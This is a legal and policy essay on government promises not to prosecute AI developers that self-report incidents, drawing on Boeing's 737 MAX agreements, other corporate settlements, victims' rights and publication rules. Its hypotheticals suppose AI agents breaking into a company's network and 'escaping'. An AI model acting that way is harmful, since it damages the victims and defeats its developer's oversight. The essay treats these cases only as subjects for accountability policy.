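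Europe's general privacy law, the GDPR, shows how regulation can favour large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg studied more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology suppliers they used, such as advertising and analytics companies. In the week after enforcement began in 2018, the websites cut their use of these suppliers by 15 per cent for EU visitors and were more likely to drop the smaller ones. Concentration in the supplier market rose by 17 per cent, partly because Google and Facebook gained share. The overall effect had faded by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

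Amodei's answer about exemptions does not solve this problem, because a small company benefits when Congress exempts it from a burdensome rule but is worse off when an agency leaves it out of a protection. The shield should be open to companies of every size, with requirements that increase with the risk. Almost any company could file a two-page notice within 72 hours. An outside review could be required only of developers whose models can hack without human help.

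### When officials have leverage over the company

A company that relies on protection it can lose may find it hard to refuse an official anything. Contrary to the capture argument, the companies may therefore be the weaker side.

The Supreme Court considered this kind of pressure in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). The association alleged that Maria Vullo, who led New York's financial regulator, had offered to overlook unrelated violations by the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped doing business with gun groups. The Court unanimously held that such an offer, if made, would violate the First Amendment. An appeals court later ruled that Vullo was immune from damages because the law had not been clear enough at the time.

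AI developers already depend on officials in several ways. In early 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its limits on using its models for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Later, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*, the White House asked the company not to widen access to its Mythos model, apparently because of the model's hacking abilities. The temporary limits on foreign access to Fable 5 followed in June. The concern about hacking may well have been justified, but a company that had just confessed to several incidents under a revocable policy would have been in a poor position to argue.

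Leverage and capture can also occur together. An official might overlook a developer's violations in return for a favour, such as a model with fewer restrictions for government use. Both sides would benefit, so neither would have a reason to expose the arrangement.

### Matching safeguards to the dangers

| Danger | Safeguard | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The enforcer goes easy on companies to keep reports coming | A separate office receives the reports | The president can direct both offices |
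| Evaluators soften or withhold findings | Publication deadlines and inspector-general reviews | The president can dismiss inspectors general |
| An industry body protects its members | Public-interest groups get a seat | A group may grow too close to the companies or block every deal |
| Only large companies qualify | Published terms, open to all | Small companies may lack the staff to meet them |
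| Terms drift over time | Expiry dates | Each renewal invites lobbying |
| Officials use protection as leverage | Written grounds for withdrawal and a right to answer first | Officials can apply pressure with other powers |

Sending reports to a separate agency worked in aviation because pilots trusted NASA, which had its own budget and reputation. NIST, the suggested recipient for voluntary AI reports, is CAISI's parent institute, and the White House's treatment of CAISI shows how easily the separation could disappear. Congress could make the separation more durable by writing the recipient's duties and reporting line into law.

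The seat for public-interest groups comes from Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They noticed that the conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate, such as repeated dealings and wide discretion, also make capture easier. They proposed that a public-interest group see everything the regulator sees, sit in on negotiations and have the same power to sue. Groups would compete for the role, so that another could replace one that had become too friendly with the industry.

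An AI agency could adopt the first two parts of this plan, but Congress would have to grant the power to sue. The group's access to information would conflict with the secrecy that encourages developers to report. Its representatives could sign confidentiality agreements and see the full file, including the account of who knew what, but publish only their view of whether the terms were fair. Suitable people may be hard to find, because many experts in such a small field have worked for a developer or hope to.

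Inspectors general are good at detecting when an agency gradually becomes lenient without announcing it. One documented the FAA's lax treatment of Southwest Airlines. An inspector general could check every agreement signed with AI developers in a year against the published terms and list the exceptions, showing whether large companies received more of them. But President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025. A judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

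Expiry dates force officials to show that a policy works instead of continuing it out of habit. They also let opponents demand concessions in exchange for renewal, as Senator Paul did with the 2015 information-sharing law. An official could likewise hint that renewal depends on a company's help with something else. The suggested terms would ease both problems by permanently protecting past reports. Officials could not threaten to withdraw that protection, and developers would have less need to lobby for renewal.

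## Keeping the parties accountable to courts, injured people and the public

An enforcement shield can escape public control even if the industry has not captured any officials. An honest prosecutor and a cooperative company can settle a public wrong between themselves, with no independent finding of what happened, no say for the people it hurt and no judge able to refuse the deal. Better terms do not fully answer this accountability objection, because it is about who agreed to the terms.

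The objection applies to some deals much more than others.

| How the matter ends | Who establishes the facts | What injured people can do | Who can refuse the deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilty plea | The company admits them, and a judge checks that they support the charge | Speak in court before the judge decides | The judge |
| Deferred prosecution agreement | The company and prosecutors agree on a statement | Confer with prosecutors | A judge, but only on very narrow grounds |
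| Non-prosecution agreement or declination before any charge | Prosecutors, with the company's help | Very little that a court will enforce | Nobody outside the department |
| FTC consent order | The FTC makes allegations, which the company usually doesn't admit | Send comments for 30 days | The commissioners, after reading the comments |
| AI incident agreement on the ten suggested terms | The developer, in its own report | Learn of the incident from the developer | Nobody outside the agencies |

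The proposed AI agreement is therefore among the weakest on this measure. The payroll company would hear about the break-in but could not object to the deal or correct the developer's account.

A signed promise not to bring a case closes the matter, so injured people lose more if nobody consults them than they do when a prosecutor quietly declines a case, which a successor can still bring. Defenders of such deals can point out that prosecutors drop cases every day without asking a judge, and that a signed agreement at least secures repairs and leaves a record.

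### Boeing's first agreement

Boeing's dealings with the Justice Department are the best test of the objection, although Boeing, unlike a developer that volunteers an incident, did not report itself.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Boeing had changed a flight-control system, and pilots did not know enough about the change. Prosecutors alleged that two Boeing employees had deliberately misled the Federal Aviation Administration about it. In February 2020 a representative of victims' families contacted the Justice Department, which wrongly replied that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. The department later blamed "a regrettable and inadvertent internal miscommunication", according to the appeals court's opinion in *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026).

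In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States and filed a deferred prosecution agreement the same day. AINonline's *Boeing To Pay $2.5 billion in Penalties for 737 Max Misdeeds* (2021) divides the total into $1.77 billion for Boeing's airline customers, $500 million for the victims' families and a criminal penalty of $243.6 million, which is less than a tenth of the total.

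Boeing also promised to improve its compliance programme over three years. According to PubKGroup, a legal news service, the department attributed the concealment to particular individuals and decided that misconduct was not pervasive, so it did not require an independent monitor. Prosecutors relied largely on Boeing's own progress reports.

The families asked a federal judge in Texas, Reed O'Connor, to set the agreement aside. In October 2022 he ruled that the dead passengers were victims of Boeing's crime, which gave their relatives rights in the case. At a later hearing, Boeing pleaded not guilty to the conspiracy it had already admitted in the agreement. In February 2023 O'Connor found that the department had violated the families' rights by not consulting them, but held that he had no authority to supervise the agreement. He also said the facts did not support the claim that Boeing remained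 a threat to public safety, as The Texas Tribune (2023) reported.

Eleven months later, on 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, two days before the agreement's three-year term was due to end. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, found that four bolts were missing. Boeing workers had opened the panel for a repair without recording it.

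### Who decided that Boeing had broken its promises

On 14 May 2024 the Justice Department told the court that Boeing had breached the agreement. The department's *United States v. The Boeing Company* describes the breach as a failure to design, implement and enforce a programme to prevent and detect fraud throughout the company's operations. Boeing said it had honoured the agreement, and no judge ever decided who was right.

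The agreement dealt mainly with honesty towards regulators, but poor work in the factory also endangered passengers. It was not written to catch the missing bolts, and the department did not base its finding on them. An outside monitor of the fraud programme might not have noticed the missing bolts either, though one with access to the factory's records would have had a better chance of finding the problem.

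Boeing then agreed to plead guilty. O'Connor rejected the plea in December 2024, objecting to how little control he would have over the monitor and to a provision about diversity in choosing one. A new administration took office the next month, and in May 2025 the department signed a non-prosecution agreement instead.

| | 2021 agreement | 2024 plea | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | No | Yes | No |
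| Outside check | None | Independent monitor for three years | Consultant chosen by Boeing |
| New fine | $243.6 million | $243.6 million | $243.6 million |
| Other money | $1.77 billion for airlines, $500 million for families | At least $455 million for safety and compliance; judge to decide compensation | $455 million for safety and compliance, $444.5 million for families |
| What the judge did | Let the case pause | Rejected the plea | Dismissed the charge |

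O'Connor could reject the guilty plea, but in practice he could not reject the weaker deal that replaced it. The change of administration may explain much of that outcome. Even so, if judges can reject only the stricter kind of settlement, prosecutors and companies have a reason to choose the weaker kind.

The department signed the 2025 agreement before asking O'Connor to dismiss the charge. According to Fortune (2025), about 30 families asked him to refuse and appoint a special prosecutor, while the department said the families of 110 victims either supported settling before trial or did not oppose this agreement. Because families took different positions, a right to be heard would not have determined which of them the department should follow.

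On 6 November 2025 O'Connor dismissed the case while agreeing with much of the objectors' argument. He wrote that the deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" and noted that it let Boeing pick its own consultant, which Fortune (2025) also reported. He called the department's worry about losing at trial "unserious", since it held a confession signed by Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer (quoted in The Texas Lawbook). But he concluded that a judge could not block a dismissal just because he disagreed with the government about the public interest.

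The families appealed to the Fifth Circuit and lost on 31 March 2026. The court held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already released the department from it. It also held that the department had met its duty to confer with the families through a video call two weeks before the 2025 agreement, and that victims' rights law gave the court no power to review the merits of the dismissal.

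Paul Cassell, the families' lawyer, called this a "bait-and-switch" because the same court had turned the families away in 2023 for coming too early (*A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He is not neutral, but he describes the sequence accurately. The families asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling let companies exploit a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026). The court refused in May (Curley, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026).

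### Why judges have so little power over these deals

O'Connor's position was typical, as two earlier appeals court decisions show.

*United States v. Fokker Services* (2016) resembles the AI bargain because the company reported its own violations. Fokker, a Dutch aviation firm, disclosed that it had sold parts and services to customers in Iran, Sudan and Burma in breach of American sanctions and export rules, and agreed to pay $21 million. A trial judge rejected the deal as far too lenient, noting that prosecutors had charged no individuals and required no independent monitor. The federal appeals court in Washington reversed him, holding that prosecutors decide whether to charge and whom. The law requires a judge's approval to pause the deadline for trial, but the court held that the judge may check only that the pause is really meant to let the company show good conduct.

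*United States v. HSBC* (2017) concerned what happens after a judge approves the pause. The bank had agreed in 2012 to pay about $1.9 billion over sanctions violations and its failure to stop Mexican drug traffickers from laundering money. Unlike Boeing, it had an independent monitor. A customer with a mortgage complaint asked to see the monitor's report, and the trial judge ordered the release of an edited version. The Second Circuit reversed that order. It held that the judge had no general power to supervise the agreement without some sign of government misconduct, so the report played no part in a judicial decision and the public had no right to read it.

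Both rulings are based on the separation of powers. A judge who could insist on harsher terms would in effect be deciding whom to prosecute. The principle also protects defendants, because it prevents judges from starting prosecutions that the government has declined.

Congress can have judges review government settlements more closely before approving them. The Tunney Act of 1974 requires the Justice Department to publish a proposed civil antitrust settlement for 60 days of comments, and a judge can approve it only after finding it in the public interest. In England, a deferred prosecution agreement takes effect only if a judge declares in open court that it serves the interests of justice and that its terms are fair, reasonable and proportionate. Prosecutors there still choose whether to seek an agreement, so judges can review agreements without taking over the prosecutor's role.

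Holding a full hearing for every AI incident would be too slow and too public. But an agreement that excuses deaths, serious injury or a deliberate crime should go through a procedure like this. For smaller incidents, a senior official who did not negotiate the deal could review it.

### What the Crime Victims' Rights Act adds

The Crime Victims' Rights Act of 2004 gives victims the right to confer with prosecutors, to be treated fairly, and to receive timely notice of a plea bargain or deferred prosecution agreement. Victims can ask a court to enforce these rights, but the Act does not let them veto a deal. Its notice provision does not mention non-prosecution agreements.

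In *In re Wild* (2021), one of Jeffrey Epstein's victims challenged his secret 2007 deal with federal prosecutors in Florida. The federal appeals court covering Florida held that victims cannot bring their own lawsuit under the Act if prosecutors have not filed a charge. The Boeing families could at least get into court because the department had charged the company.

The Act would probably not help the payroll company. It defines a crime victim as someone directly harmed by a federal offence, and prosecutors may conclude that there was no offence because nobody at the developer intended the break-in. In that case, neither the company nor its 2,000 workers would be crime victims. The Act also does not cover an FTC promise not to bring a civil case.

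Agencies can fill some of this gap themselves. Before signing an agreement, they could send the victim a summary of the incident, allow ten working days for a reply, and record in writing how they dealt with it. The victim might spot an error in the developer's account, such as the date the agent first logged in. The agencies could sign sooner if the agent was still active and the developer would not share the details without protection.

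Private lawsuits are another way to hold a company accountable, and the Boeing agreements did not prevent them. In August 2026 a jury awarded $29 million to the family of a United Nations engineer killed in the Ethiopian crash, according to Law360's *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash*. More than a dozen lawsuits over the blown-out panel were under way in Washington state, where a retired judge was overseeing the exchange of evidence, according to Law360's *Boeing 737 Max Door Plug Suits Get Special Discovery Judge*.

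Shareholders did worse in court. Reuters' *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout* (2026) reports that they lost the right to sue as a group over Boeing's statements about safety, and Law360's *Boeing Beats Suit Over Board's 737 Max Safety Oversight* reports that another suit, against Boeing's directors, failed. Private lawsuits can compensate people whom prosecutors have disappointed, but they are a poor way to check whether a company has kept its promises to the government.

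### What the public can find out

The public learned about the missing bolts from the NTSB a month after the accident, not from Boeing's reports to prosecutors. An AI developer that reports an incident might face no comparable public investigation, so the secrecy rules matter more in its case.

Reporters could ask for an incident report under the Freedom of Information Act, but the agency would probably withhold much of it as confidential business information. The agency can also withhold records whose release would interfere with an open investigation, but that reason usually no longer applies once it signs a deal and closes the case. It must then release any part that it can reasonably separate from the confidential material, though the developer can sue to block the release.

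The Act covers only records that an agency controls. If the developer lets officials read an incident report on its servers but gives them no copy, a reporter may have nothing to request. The agreement should therefore require the developer to deliver a copy. The 2022 law on cyber incidents exempts reports made under it from public-records requests, but requires the government to publish anonymised findings every quarter.

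The White House's December memo makes the problem more pressing, because the public would otherwise not know about many of the incidents it covers. Neither 정 nor Stan mentions any plan to publish what the government learns.

Employees are often the only other source of information. Federal law protects workers who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud at a public company or safety violations in aviation. California's frontier-AI law protects staff who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, but it may not cover an engineer who reports a smaller break-in. Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in 2025, would protect employees who report AI security flaws or violations.

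Even without action by Congress, an incident agreement can bar the developer from retaliating against employees and state that its confidentiality terms do not restrict what they tell the government. It should also say that an employee's own knowledge counts as independent evidence. Otherwise, a developer that expected an engineer to come forward could report first and argue that the engineer's testimony came from a lead in its report.

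### Publishing the facts while protecting the reporter

The strongest counterargument is that developers will report incidents because the reports stay secret. Pilots trust NASA with their reports partly because it removes their names, and a developer that expects its incident to reach the newspapers may decide not to report it. The public would then get no report, and the problem would not be fixed.

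The reply is right about some publicity, but how much depends on what the developer expects to lose by staying silent. In the earlier example with $40 million in private damages, silence cost the developer $18 million on average. With full federal immunity, it would report if its chance of then paying damages was 45 per cent or less (0.45 × $40 million = $18 million). If better protection for whistleblowers raised the chance of discovery from 20 to 30 per cent, silence would cost $27 million on average, and the developer would report even with a 67 per cent chance of paying damages.

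These sums leave out repair costs and lost customers, both of which make reporting less attractive. They still show that secrecy and whistleblower protection are partly substitutes, because an agency can publish more if employees are likely to reveal the incident anyway.

The NTSB's approach is a useful compromise. It publishes its investigations, but federal law bars people suing for damages from using the Board's accident reports, including its findings about probable cause. Plaintiffs can use the investigators' factual reports, but they have to prove fault themselves.

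For AI incidents, the agencies could divide the information like this:

| Information | Who receives it | When |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent took, and how to secure the system | The victim | At once |
| The technique the agent used | Other developers | As soon as sharing it is safe |
| Dates, type of system, harm, cause and repair | The public | After the repair, or within 90 days at the latest |
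| The signed agreement, including the developer's name and the claims given up | The public | With the facts above |
| Who at the developer knew what, and when | The agencies and their inspectors general | With the full account |

Being named harms a developer more than any other part of publication, because customers may leave and an injured person will know whom to sue. But an agreement that gives up a public claim is an act of government, which favors publishing the name, and the Justice Department already publishes its declinations (decisions not to prosecute). For a near miss that harmed no outsider, the agencies give up very little, so they can publish the lesson without the name.

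Unless Congress prohibits it, plaintiffs could try to use the published facts in court. Agencies should therefore describe what happened and leave out judgements such as "the developer should have noticed", though this won't remove the risk of a lawsuit. If developers stop reporting after the first few publications, the agencies may have to delay naming them or ask Congress for an evidence rule like the NTSB's.

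### Checking the repairs

Boeing's case suggests that a company's own progress reports are not enough, and HSBC's shows that the public may not learn what a monitor finds. The agency should therefore choose the monitor, as it would choose an evaluator, and publish a short statement on whether the developer has met each duty.

The monitor should test whether the repair works. Checking only whether the developer has improved its compliance manual could miss the danger, much as a programme to prevent fraud had little to do with bolts. One test by an outside specialist may be enough for a minor escape, while repeated incidents could justify giving a monitor access to the developer's logs for a year or more.

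### Declaring a breach

The department alone decided that Boeing was in breach, and it did so four months after a highly public accident. It was too eager with Stolt-Nielsen, revoking the company's leniency without hearing from it first. A fair procedure has to guard against both slow decisions and hasty ones.

If the agency suspects a breach, it could give the developer written notice and 30 days to answer, then have an official who did not negotiate the deal decide whether the developer broke it. The agency should publish the decision and the reasons for it. A victim, employee or public-interest group should be able to present evidence of a breach and get a written answer within a fixed time. In England, prosecutors must prove a breach to a judge before a deferred prosecution agreement can be ended because of it. Congress could adopt that rule for the most serious cases.

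Ending all protection for every lapse would frighten developers away. The penalty should depend on what the developer did:

| Breach | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Files the full account late | Pays a sum fixed in the agreement |
| Misses the repair deadline, but no new incident follows | Pays the fixed sum and must pass an outside test before resuming |
| Misses the deadline, and the same flaw causes another incident | The agencies can bring the old civil case and the new one |
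| Lies in the report or destroys evidence | All protection ends, and prosecutors can use the report |

In the third case, the original report should stay protected, so the agencies would need other evidence to pursue the old incident. They could not then use an honest developer's own words against it just because a repair failed. Deception is different because the developer obtained the promise by giving a false account.

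### Bringing back old claims

An agency cannot revive a claim after its time limit has passed unless the agreement preserves the claim. The 2025 Boeing agreement allows prosecutors to bring charges whose time limit had not passed when the parties signed it. The families argued that this clause would be ineffective and that the time limit for charging Boeing had already passed. The Fifth Circuit disagreed because the charge filed in 2021 was still pending when Boeing signed.

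An AI developer that reports an incident will usually face no pending charge, so the agreement itself has to pause the time limit for bringing one. Suppose a developer's AI agent breaks into a network on 1 March 2027, which means the five-year limit ends on 1 March 2032. The developer signs an agreement on 1 June 2027, promising to preserve evidence for five years. In April 2032, an engineer reveals that the developer deleted the logs. The agency is a month too late to bring the original case, even though the developer's duties have two months left.

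If the developer had agreed to pause the time limit from the date of signing until its duties ended, the agency would still have 4 years and 9 months from 1 June 2032 to bring its claim. That is a long time to leave an old claim open, so the agreement could cap it at one year. The developer would then know that, barring a new dispute, the matter would end on 1 June 2033.

### When the agreement ends

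The Boeing agreement had nearly expired when the accident prompted a closer look. Prosecutors still had time to investigate because they had six months after it expired to decide whether to drop the charge. An AI agreement needs a similar period, and its duties should continue while an allegation of breach is unresolved.

Before the developer's duties end, the agency should publish a statement that the developer has met them, or explain which ones it has not. After that, a change of policy or president should not be grounds for reopening the matter. The exception for lies and destroyed evidence should remain as long as the agreement preserves the original claim. Otherwise, a developer could gain permanent protection by hiding its breach until the final day.

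The agencies should also publish how many protections they grant. Law professors at Duke and the University of Virginia already maintain a public registry of federal corporate prosecutions and agreements, but outsiders can't count promises that the government doesn't disclose. A yearly table could list reports received, agreements signed, requests refused, claims given up, victims notified and protections withdrawn. It should also show how many repairs someone outside the company tested, because a lack of withdrawals is encouraging only if the repairs were tested.
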